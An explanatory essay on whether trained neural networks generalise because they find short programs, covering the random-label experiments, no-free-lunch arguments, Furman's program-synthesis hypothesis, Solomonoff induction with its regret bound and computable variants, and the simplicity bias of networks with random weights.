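# Do trained neural networks generalise because they find short programs?

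## The puzzle of generalisation and the claim that networks find short programs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through layers of simple arithmetic and returns an output, such as the label "frog". The builder chooses the arrangement of the layers (the architecture), and training then sets the weights. Training starts from random weights and a sample of examples with known answers. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, takes a few examples at a time, measures the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes through the sample, a large network often gets every training example right.

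A neural network is useful for its accuracy on new inputs, since the training examples already come with answers. Researchers estimate this accuracy on test data, which they draw from the same source as the training data and keep out of training. A network generalises to the extent that its test accuracy is close to its training accuracy. This is not guaranteed, because a network could get every training example right by storing it with its answer, and would then have to guess on everything else. Trained networks mostly do far better than guessing, and researchers disagree about why. One answer, which borrows from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, is that training tends to produce something like a short program for the task, and that short programs predict well.

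### The random-label experiment

An older explanation of generalisation is based on the whole set of functions that a learner could return. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the key quantity is the set's capacity, roughly how flexibly its members can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small compared with the number of examples, then with high probability the training error is close to the true error for every function in the set, so this guarantee holds whichever function training returns. Large networks have more weights than training examples, and their capacity is too great for a useful guarantee of this kind. One could still hope that gradient descent reaches only a small part of the set.

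Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with all the training labels replaced by random ones, keeping everything else the same. The results below come from runs without an added penalty on complexity.

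| Architecture | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (reduced version) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet (reduced version) | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did no better on the test set than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes. Training took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted the training set when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, an Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories, though nobody had tuned its settings for this task.

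This rules out the hope that gradient descent reaches only a low-capacity set of functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if it did, training error and true error would have to be close on random labels too. True error on random labels is necessarily high, so training error would also have been high, but it was close to zero.

Explicit penalties do not make the older explanation work either. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 86.03%. Random cropping of the images, which in effect adds training data, raised it to 89.31%. But the network already generalised without either technique. Penalties do sometimes restrict what a network can fit. For example, AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

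The three architectures in the table have similar numbers of weights and fit the true labels equally well, but their test accuracies range from 52% to 86%. Neither the fit nor the number of weights can explain that spread, so much of it must come from the architecture. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that even networks trained on random labels learn properties of the images, which can help or hurt when training continues on other labels.

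Some researchers find this less strange than the literature suggests. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) reproduces the combination of perfect fit and good generalisation in simple linear models. He attributes it to a soft inductive bias. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another when both fit the data, and a soft one does this without ruling any solution out. This explanation seems right, but it leaves open what the preference in neural networks is and why it suits real data.

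### Why a learner needs a bias

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves by counting that a learner with no preference among functions cannot generalise. Suppose the learner is looking for a function from n possible inputs to k possible outputs, and has seen the correct output for m of the inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs can still have any of the k outputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations. If we fix the output for one unseen input, n − m − 1 inputs remain free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions still fit. This number is the same whichever output we fix, so the observations alone don't favour any output. Such results are called "no free lunch" theorems.

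Their example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these observations. Of these, about 15 quintillion (19¹⁵) send 0 to 0. The same number send 0 to each of the other 18 outputs, so no answer has a majority.

Most people would answer 0 anyway, because the function f(x) = x fits. But so does f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), where one divides the result by 19 and keeps the remainder. The added product is zero at all three observed inputs, but at 0 the function gives 9. Capacity does not separate the two candidates. The straight lines make up only 361 of the 130,321 polynomials of degree up to three, but the cubics of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which include this one, also number 361. A preference for low-degree polynomials would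 settle this case but fail in others. For example, rounding down to the nearest multiple of ten is also a simple operation, and low-degree polynomials fit it badly.

Experience alone cannot supply the preference for straight lines, even if they have worked before. Ebtekar and colleagues argue this by repeating the count with each past problem as an input and its full solution as the output. The next problem is then an unseen input, and every possible solution to it is equally common among the functions that fit the past problems. Evolution alone cannot supply the preference either. Suppose every possible function is wired into equally many creatures, and a creature dies when it gets the day's input wrong. The survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. A learner therefore needs some bias before it sees any data. Sterkenburg (2026) concludes more generally in *Solomonoff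 induction* that every learning method carries assumptions that make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others.

The count treats all functions as equally likely, but a learner can be biased towards some of them. An object's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given language. A typical function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs has no pattern, and listing its outputs takes about 81 bits. There are fewer than 2⁷¹ binary strings of 70 bits or less, so in any given language fewer than one function in 800 has a description that short. The function f(x) = x is one of these exceptions in every ordinary programming language. If most tasks that people care about are also exceptions, a learner with a simplicity bias, meaning an inductive bias towards solutions with short descriptions, can do well on them while doing badly on the patternless majority. Solomonoff's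 theory builds in such a bias by giving a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, and no algorithm can compute K in general.

### Furman's hypothesis

The idea that neural networks do something like this is common at AI companies, more in conversation than in print. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked in the launch discussion of GPT-4.5 why unsupervised learning works, his colleague Daniel Selsam answered "Compression" and went on to discuss Solomonoff induction. Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) quotes the exchange and is the strongest recent statement of the idea, though Furman claims no originality for it. Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification or fits a set of examples. Furman hypothesises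 that deep learning works because it performs a tractable version of this search, with a preference for simple programs.

Furman defines a program as a solution that composes simple pieces, each operating on only a few inputs. The definition comes from what the standard models of computation have in common. A Turing machine's rule table operates on one cell of the tape at a time, and a gate in a Boolean circuit takes two or three bits. Complicated behaviour comes from how the pieces are combined. The limit on inputs is essential because a piece that took the whole input at once could be a lookup table. The pieces may operate on continuous quantities as well as bits.

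The hypothesis is about the computation that a network learns in training. If it were only about the architecture, it would be trivially true, because every neural network is composed of small arithmetic steps. Furman compares the architecture to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The weights correspond to the configuration, and the resulting circuit can be much simpler than the grid. The hypothesis also excludes methods such as polynomial regression, where a person chooses a narrow family of functions to suit the problem. Deep networks can express nearly any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently, so it would be surprising if gradient descent found simple programs in so large a space.

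This view offers a simple explanation of the random-label experiment. The true labels of CIFAR-10 follow regularities that a fairly short program can capture, so a search biased towards simplicity finds such a program, which also works on new photographs. No short program fits random labels, so training eventually produces something close to a lookup table, which is useless on the test set.

Furman writes that "this is a hypothesis". The evidence from inside networks shows that they can learn compositional solutions, and that in a few well-studied cases these appeared together with generalisation. It does not show that this always happens or that a consistent bias towards simplicity exists. There is also no formal account yet of what a program is in a space of continuous weights. Weights that implement one program can be changed smoothly into weights that implement another, and no point marks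 the change. Nobody knows how gradient descent, which uses only local information, could do efficiently what explicit program search does in exponential time or worse.

Most trained networks look messy inside, and clean, complete reconstructions are rare. Furman answers that a neuroscientist who probed the transistors of a games console would also see a mess, although the chip certainly runs programs. This is a fair reply to the claim that the mess refutes the hypothesis. But it also means that failing to find programs is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis hard to test by inspection alone.

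### Function and mechanism

Furman's essay distinguishes between a network's weights, the effective program they implement, and the function that program computes. The effective program is the mechanism by which the network gets from input to output. Two different mechanisms can compute the same function. For addition modulo 113, a complete table of sums and a procedure based on trigonometry give identical answers for every pair of numbers. A small network trained on some of the pairs can learn the trigonometric procedure.

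Artemy, a commenter on the essay, objected that generalisation is a property of the function, not of the program that computes it. The table and the trigonometric procedure generalise equally well if they give the same answers, so the hypothesis ought to be about functions with low Kolmogorov complexity. He added that all networks of a given architecture are equally long as programs, since their length is the number of weights times the bits per weight, so searching among them cannot literally be a search for shorter programs.

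Furman replied that the effective program can be much smaller than the network that contains it. A dead neuron, one that never fires, contributes nothing, so a large network with many of them works like a smaller network. A function is simple if some short program for it exists, but gradient descent uses only the current weights and their immediate surroundings, so it can't find a program just because one exists. Two settings of the weights that compute exactly the same function can have different gradients, and training will then take them to different places.

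Both points seem correct. Once training has stopped, test accuracy depends only on the function the network computes, not on how it computes it. The mechanism matters during training, because it affects which functions training can reach and which it is likely to settle on. An explanation of generalisation that starts from mechanisms must therefore also explain why compact ones compute functions that are right about new inputs. Furman accepted this in the same discussion, saying that the learner needs a simplicity bias and that real tasks need to have simple solutions.

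### What the explanation has to establish

For short programs to explain why networks generalise, four things have to hold:

- Among the settings of the weights that fit the data, those with short descriptions must have some advantage, for instance because they fill a larger share of the space of weights or because they need smaller weights.
- Gradient descent, as people actually run it, must follow that advantage.
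- The trained network must contain a compact mechanism that does the work, and not just a function that happens to look simple from outside.
- Short descriptions must predict well on the tasks in question.

Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for all of them. The space of weights could be biased towards simple functions and gradient descent could still find complex ones, and a compact mechanism could still be wrong. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, divide the problem similarly and attribute the performance of deep networks to an interplay between architecture, training algorithm and structure in the data.

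Artemy raised a difficulty for the whole scheme. Algorithmic simplicity is supposed to be a bias for every domain, yet test accuracy depends substantially on the choice of architecture and the use of altered copies of the training images. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reported 52% test accuracy for a fully connected network and 86% for Inception on the same photographs. Either different architectures have simplicity biases of different strength, or the language in which simplicity is measured differs between them, or something besides simplicity is involved.

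Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to generalisation, as the classical theorems do for the capacity of a set of functions. They think people have used the word "simplicity" in place of an argument that short programs should be accurate. Ebtekar and colleagues propose to fill this gap by measuring program length relative to the information a learner already has, but they too insist that description length depends on the language. For any set of preferences, one can devise a language that gives the preferred solutions the shortest descriptions, and the preferences then count as a simplicity bias. The claim that networks favour short descriptions can therefore be tested only against a language chosen without looking at what the networks favour.

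## How Solomonoff induction weighs programs and what it guarantees

Furman's hypothesis borrows from Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence. The data arrive as a string of bits, and before each new bit the predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. The setting is very general because words, labels and pictures can be coded as bits. The method has strong guarantees, but no computer can run it.

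### From coin flips to predictions

The method starts from a universal computer that reads one stream of bits, the program, and writes another, the output. It cannot erase output bits, and it can imitate any other computer of this kind after reading a code for that computer. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, considers feeding this machine random bits, each chosen by tossing a fair coin. The probability that the tosses begin with a particular string of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ. A given 10-bit program therefore turns up about once in a thousand tries, and each additional bit halves the chance.

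The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Many programs may print x, so we add up their chances:

M(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵖ⁾

The sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and L(p) is the program's length in bits. Each program counts only up to the bit at which x is complete, so that no run of tosses counts twice. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Programs that failed to print x drop out, and the others contribute in proportion to their weights, 2⁻ᴸ. (A program's weight is a share of probability and has nothing to do with the weights of a network.)

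Suppose that the sequence so far is 010101…, and that a 50-bit program on our machine prints this alternation for ever. Suppose also that a 10-bit instruction makes the machine copy whatever follows it to the output, so that memorising n bits takes 10 + n bits. If these were the only two programs, the prediction would develop like this:

| Bits seen | Weight of the alternating program | Weight of the memorised string | Probability given to the correct next bit |
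|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 50.05% |
| 38 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁸ | 60% |
| 40 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 75% |
| 42 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵² | 90% |
| 50 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 99.95% |

A program that memorises the string is short while the string is short, but it doesn't help predict the next bit, because storing a 0 takes as much code as storing a 1. Each new bit halves the memorising program's weight. After 100 bits, the alternating program outweighs it by a factor of 2⁶⁰, about a billion billion.

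The real sum includes many more programs, and most of the remaining doubt comes from those that print the pattern with an exception. A program that alternates for 100 bits and then prints only 1s must specify the number 100. If that takes 15 extra bits, the program's weight is 2⁻⁶⁵, and it adds about 1 in 33,000 to the probability that the pattern breaks at the next bit.

### The regret bound

The guarantee measures error by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is one bit for a probability of one half, two bits for one quarter, and zero for a probability of one. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so a predictor that gives the string x probability ν(x) has a total loss of −log₂ ν(x).

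The universal prior is a mixture of predictors. The first coin tosses select a code for some computer, and the later tosses feed that computer, which may use them as a source of chance. The mixture therefore includes predictors such as "each bit is 1 with probability 0.7", as well as programs that print one fixed sequence. Take any predictor ν in the mixture and write w for its weight, which is 2⁻ᴸ if its code has L bits. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and wν(x) is one of them, so

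M(x) ≥ w ν(x).

This property is known as dominance. Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) − log₂ w.

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is ν's total loss. The mixture's regret, the amount by which its loss exceeds ν's, is therefore at most −log₂ w, or L bits, which completes the proof.

The alternating program in the example loses nothing, so the universal prior loses at most 50 bits on the alternating sequence, however long it continues. Over a million bits, that averages at most 0.00005 bits per prediction. The universal prior gives the correct bit a probability below 1/2 fewer than 50 times, because each such prediction loses more than one bit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a similar result, that the probabilities assigned to wrong bits add up to at most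 ln(1/w), which is about 35 here.

The proof assumes nothing about where x comes from, and Ebtekar and colleagues stress that an adversary may choose the sequence. But the guarantee is only comparative. If the bits come from a fair coin, no program can be expected to predict them well, and the universal prior also loses about one bit per step.

It is circular to argue that the simple guess will probably be right because the data are simple. If short programs are likely to have produced the data, then a predictor that favours short programs will do well, but that assumption is as hard to defend as the conclusion. By the counting argument, the past success of simple guesses can't support the assumption either, and Hume had already objected to justifying induction by its own record.

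An older theorem of Solomonoff's, from 1978, assumes that some computable random process generates the data. Under that assumption, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one, and the expected total error is at most −log₂ of the weight of that process. Some writers have taken this as a proof of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Sterkenburg objected in 2016 that any such mixture converges on the truth if the truth is one of its components. The theorem shows that a predictor which assumes a computable source does well if there is one: "We got out what we put in, after all." This objection doesn't apply to the regret bound, which does not guarantee that the predictions are close to the truth.

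### Changing the machine

The length of a program depends on the reference machine. Suppose U and V are two universal computers. U can imitate V after reading an interpreter, which takes some number of bits, c. We can turn any program for V into a program for U by putting the interpreter in front of it. For every string x, then,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

and the same holds in the other direction with another constant. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. It extends to the universal priors: M_U(x) is at least 2⁻ᶜ times M_V(x), so changing from V to U adds at most c bits to the total loss on any sequence.

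The constant does not depend on x, but it can be arbitrarily large. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the theorem gives no useful information about a sequence of 5,000 bits. Sterkenburg points out that the complexities per bit converge if we fix two machines and let the sequence grow, but that their complexities can differ by any amount if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines. This is because we can build a machine that prints that sequence on a very short command. For some sequences, the predictions of two universal priors never converge.

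Solomonoff long regarded this dependence on the choice of machine as a serious flaw and looked for a machine that was not arbitrary. According to Sterkenburg's 2016 paper, he later accepted the choice as a subjective but unavoidable piece of prior information.

### Why no computer can run it

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. The argument applies to any predictor that a computer can run. We can build a sequence by always making the next bit the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The predictor's loss is then at least one bit at every step, so its total loss grows without limit. But the sequence is computable, since a program that contains the predictor's code and this rule will print it, and that program would predict the sequence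 with no loss.

Every computable predictor therefore has unbounded regret against some other computable predictor. The universal prior has bounded regret against each of them, so it cannot be computable. Adding the better predictor to a computable mixture does not help, because the enlarged mixture is also computable, and the same construction gives a new sequence on which its regret is unbounded.

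To calculate M(x), we would have to know which programs will eventually print x, and some run for a very long time with no sign of whether they will. We can estimate M(x) by running all programs for longer and longer and adding each program's weight once it has printed x. The estimate rises towards M(x), but we never know how far below M(x) it still is. A prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can move up or down as the programs run, and anyone who needs one has to stop at some point. Sterkenburg observes that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which can no longer be universal.

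Putnam's construction also shows a limit of the regret bound. Ebtekar and colleagues note that if the predictor has to name the next bit and we count its mistakes, there is a sequence on which the universal prior gets every bit wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" gets at least half of those bits right, and both have very short programs. The guarantee without assumptions holds for log loss because a predictor can hedge by giving probabilities near one half. For mistake counts, Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound that holds on average if the data come from a source in the mixture. The difference between log loss and mistake counts matters for neural networks because test accuracy is measured by counting mistakes.

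### Versions with a time limit

Penalising programs for running time as well as length can make the theory computable. Leonid Levin's version, Levin search, applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check. Hutter's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007) introduces it with two algorithms, either of which may be faster. Running both in parallel at half speed takes only twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, giving a program of L bits a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the computing time, and checks every answer they produce.

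Levin search takes at most 2ᴸ times as long as a successful program of L bits needs to run and have its answer checked, as Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. If a 50-bit program could do this in one second, the bound would be about 36 million years. Hutter's algorithm replaces the factor 2ᴸ with five. It searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and runs the fastest program for which it has found one. But its time bound also includes a constant that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the constant is more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

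In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a similar penalty for prediction, which he called the speed prior. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies a variant in which a program of L bits that takes t steps to print the data has weight 2⁻ᴸ/t. If the 50-bit alternating program needs one step per bit, its weight after a million bits is about 2⁻⁷⁰ instead of 2⁻⁵⁰. The weight keeps falling as the sequence grows, so the regret no longer has a fixed upper bound. But if the rival's running time is polynomial in the length n of the sequence, −log₂ of its weight grows only in proportion to log n.

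Filan and colleagues prove that their predictor makes only a logarithmic number of errors on a deterministic sequence that some program can compute in polynomial time. For random sources that a computer can estimate in polynomial time, its expected extra loss is at most of order √(n log n). These are good guarantees for a much more realistic class of sources, but the predictor is still impractical. Their method for computing it takes doubly exponential time in general, and they prove that no polynomial-time method exists.

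Moving to computable versions also weakens the usual defence of the choice of machine, which is that different universal priors converge with more data. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations do not always converge. Someone who relies on an approximation to answer the objection that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable therefore can't also assume that more data will make the choice of machine irrelevant.

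### Dominance or simplicity

In the proof of the regret bound, a program's length matters only because it sets the weight w. Sterkenburg argued in March 2026 that the universal prior is reliable because of dominance, meaning that it gives some positive weight to every rival in a very large class. He wrote that "it is not clear what Occam's razor adds to this answer."

We can see his point by swapping the weights of a 50-bit program and a 5,000-bit program. The mixture still dominates both, so its regret is still bounded, now by 5,000 bits against the short program and 50 bits against the long one. By a theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, the altered mixture is also a universal prior, but for a different machine. Using a biased coin instead of a fair one also gives the same collection of priors, although a program's probability then no longer depends only on its length.

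Sterkenburg seems to be right about what the proof uses. But dominance alone does not determine how large the regret is. For a sequence of 1,000 bits, a regret bound of 50 is useful but one of 5,000 is not. The weights add up to at most one, so no more than 2⁵⁰ predictors can have a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ or above. Any choice of weights therefore has to favour some predictors over others, and the proof does not specify which.

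Ebtekar and colleagues, who cite Sterkenburg's chapter, answered later in 2026 that we should favour the rivals that are accessible to the learner. They therefore measure program length relative to the information the learner already has, such as software and stored data, which their machine reads from a second input tape. A program counts as short if it needs few bits beyond what is on this tape. For instance, a learner with *Hamlet* on the tape can specify the whole text with little more than its title.

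Ebtekar and colleagues then prove a sharper regret bound, in which the universal prior's extra loss against a rival is, up to a constant, at most the information about the data that the rival's code adds to the tape. A rival may have a very long code, for example one containing a list of random numbers, and still have almost no advantage if those numbers are unrelated to the data. A rival whose code contains the data it has to predict could do much better, but they also prove that no short program, even one that uses random numbers, can reliably generate such information. So if people design predictors by computable processes, nobody could deliberately write one that does much better than the universal prior with the same tape.

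This reply gives a reason to favour short programs whether or not the world is simple, which is that they are the ones a learner could plausibly find. It does not show that any of them will be accurate. Sterkenburg had himself suggested in 2016 that computability is more natural as a limit on our methods than on the world. But as his 2026 chapter explains, if only computable methods are possible, the universal prior is not a possible method.

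Ebtekar and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is an ideal that assumes unlimited computing time. They add that it can be approximated by dividing the available time among programs, as Levin search does. The approximation competes with every short and fast predictor, but it takes longer to run than that predictor by a factor exponential in the predictor's length.

Sterkenburg still doubts that the ideal gives useful guidance. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation of the universal prior for some choice of machine and time limit. All such approximations lose the universal guarantee, so any argument for using one must rest on its particular inductive bias and the data it will be used on.

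Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network is computable and so cannot reproduce the universal prior. They describe "an interesting qualitative similarity" between Solomonoff induction and networks with a simplicity bias, since both allow all hypotheses in principle and give exponentially more weight to simpler ones. The regret bound does not follow from this similarity. Deriving it for a network would require showing that the network predicts like a mixture of hypotheses and finding how much weight the mixture gives to each one.

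## Why networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions

Neural networks aren't explicitly designed to favour short programs, as Solomonoff's prior does, but researchers can test for a similar bias by choosing the weights at random. They draw every weight from a distribution and record which function the untrained network computes. Over millions of repetitions, the frequency of a function f estimates its prior probability, P(f), which is the share of weight space, measured under that distribution, that produces f. Because the networks are untrained, if simple functions appear more often than complex ones, the cause must lie in the parameter-function map. This map takes a network's weights to the function the network computes.

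### Sampling a seven-bit network

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis ran this experiment on a network that takes seven bits and returns one. It had two hidden layers of 40 units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an activation function called ReLU. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so we can write any function as a string of 128 output bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. If all these functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

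Some functions came up repeatedly. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(89r). By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1% of draws and the rarest is some 39 orders of magnitude less likely, although no sample could confirm the formula that far down. The number 89 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions, so the formula has no adjustable constants. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

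No algorithm can compute K, so they compared frequency with Lempel-Ziv complexity instead. This measure comes from a 1976 compression method that reads a string from left to right and cuts it into distinct patterns. Repetitive strings yield fewer patterns than irregular ones. The complexity is the number of patterns, averaged over the string and its reverse, times log₂ of the string's length. The strings here are 128 bits long, so the logarithm is 7. For example, a function that copies its last input bit gives the string 010101…, which has three patterns and a complexity of 21. A constant string gets 7 by convention.

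In 100 million draws of random weights, every function that appeared often had low complexity. The same was true for other measures of complexity, such as the number of operations in a simplified logical formula for the function, or how often flipping an input bit changes the output. Valle Pérez and colleagues left out functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance gives an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸ however rare the function really is.

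For a single unit with no hidden layers and no constant term, random weights provably make every possible number of 1s in the output string equally likely, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues explain in the supplement to their 2025 paper. With seven inputs, the function that always returns 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128, and all the functions with exactly 64 ones have a combined probability of 1/128. Among the functions with 64 ones, 010101… is much more common than average, so a function's probability doesn't depend only on its number of 1s.

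### An upper bound on the probability of complex outputs

Camargo and Louis had reason to expect this result. With a third colleague they had just published a bound that applies to many rules for turning inputs into outputs, not only to networks. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, proposed that the probability of getting the output x from a random input satisfies

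P(x) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(x) + b).

K̃(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, such as its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The constants a and b depend on the map and the method of estimating complexity, but not on x. Each additional bit of estimated complexity divides the upper bound by 2ᵃ.

The bound holds because any common output can be given a short description. Given the map and the size of its inputs, a short program can run the map on every input and count how often each output occurs. A standard code then gives each output x a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits, which is about 10 bits for an output with a probability of one in a thousand. The program and the codeword together specify x, so K(x) cannot be much larger than −log₂ P(x) plus the bits needed to describe the map, and a complex output therefore cannot be common.

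This argument fails if the map takes many bits to describe. Dingle and colleagues multiplied 32 input bits by a 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s and kept only the signs of the results. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler. The matrix takes 1,024 bits to specify, so the pattern in the output mostly reflects the matrix. When the researchers instead built the matrix from shifted copies of a single regular row, the common outputs were simple.

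In the sampling experiment, the weights are the inputs of the map, and the map itself is only the architecture and the procedure for evaluating it. This makes it different from the random matrix, though a network may look like one. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the map's description grows with the logarithm of the number of input bits, n, while a typical function of those inputs needs 2ⁿ bits to describe.

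The bound also requires many more inputs than outputs, a large number of outputs and a nonlinear map. The outputs must not be like the digits of π, which look random but have a short program, because a compression method would overestimate their complexity. Even when these conditions hold, replacing K with an estimate that uses two fixed constants is a conjecture. Dingle and colleagues supported it with tests on the folding of RNA molecules, a model of the daily biological clock, a model of financial trading and a system for drawing plants. For RNA molecules of 55 units, half of all sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes.

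The bound does not prove that networks have a simplicity bias, because a map that produces all its outputs equally often would also satisfy it. Showing the bias takes sampling. The bound also does not guarantee that simple outputs are common. They are common on a universal computer, because the shortest program for x is itself one of the possible inputs and has a probability of 2⁻ᴷ. But a network's weights are not programs in a general language, and a function with a short program may still need very particular weights. Dingle and colleagues found many simple outputs in their maps with probabilities far below the bound. These outputs have little total probability and, according to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, come from unusually simple inputs, which are rare. A random input usually gives an output whose probability is fairly close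 to the bound.

Some functions with very short programs are not simple for a network. One example is parity, which returns 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd. Mingard and colleagues report that a trained network can do worse than guessing on it.

Mingard (2025) offers a possible explanation in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, which studies a simplified network with discrete weights that corresponds exactly to logical formulas of one type. Each formula lists combinations of input bits and returns 1 if any listed combination is present. Mingard shows that random weights exponentially favour functions with short formulas of this type. Parity on seven bits needs a formula with 64 combinations, because flipping any single bit changes the answer, so every combination must specify all seven bits. At least for this network, random weights favour functions that are short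 in a much narrower language than a general programming language.

### Wide networks and the functions of narrow ones

Dingle's bound limits how common complex functions can be. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) prove a minimum for how common certain simple functions are. They compare a wide network, the student, with a narrow one, the teacher, that computes the correct labels. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and the activation function must return zero for an input of zero.

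In one example, the student has 1,000 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units, a single output and 8-bit weights, so Q is 256, while the teacher has only 10 hidden units. The student computes the teacher's function if ten of its units copy the teacher's and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero, which makes their incoming weights irrelevant. These conditions fix 10,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights and leave 990,000 free. A random student therefore matches the teacher with a probability of at least 256⁻¹¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁸⁸⁰⁰⁰. A function that needed one exact setting of all 1,001,000 weights would have a far smaller probability, 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁸⁰⁰⁰.

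Buzaglo and colleagues turn this probability, which they write p̃, into a guarantee of accuracy for a learner that draws random networks until one fits all the training examples. The teacher's function always fits, so the search takes about 1/p̃ draws at most on average. The learner is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p̃ functions that was fixed before it saw any data, and the classical guarantee for small sets of functions applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below ε if the number of examples is greater than

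(−ln p̃ + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

For an error of 10% in our example, this comes to about 610,000 examples, fewer than the student has weights. Counting all the student's weights in the classical way would give about 56 million examples. The quantity −ln p̃ plays the same role here as program length does in Solomonoff's regret bound. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that random search also needs fewer draws to fit a simpler target.

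In deeper networks, each spare unit requires more zeros, because every connection from it to a copied unit has to be zero. If each unit has its own scaling factor, as in some common designs, setting that factor to zero switches the unit off, so fewer zeros are needed.

The theorem explains how adding units to a network can leave its preference for simple functions almost unchanged. But it applies only if a narrow teacher exists, and for recognising frogs, that depends on what frogs look like in photographs. The theorem also measures simplicity by the size of the smallest suitable network, which can be much larger than the shortest program.

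### Weakening the bias with large weights

ReLU networks show nearly the same bias however large their random weights are. This makes it hard to tell whether the bias or some other property of the networks is responsible for good generalisation. Mingard and colleagues therefore used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and the same seven input bits. They drew 100 million sets of weights from each of several normal distributions, whose standard deviation, adjusted for layer width, ranged from 1 to 8.

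When the weight scale exceeds about 1, a deep tanh network enters the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and even similar inputs can get unrelated outputs. Mingard and colleagues found that the simplicity bias weakened as the weights grew. They also proved that the bias disappears in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight size, where all functions are equally likely.

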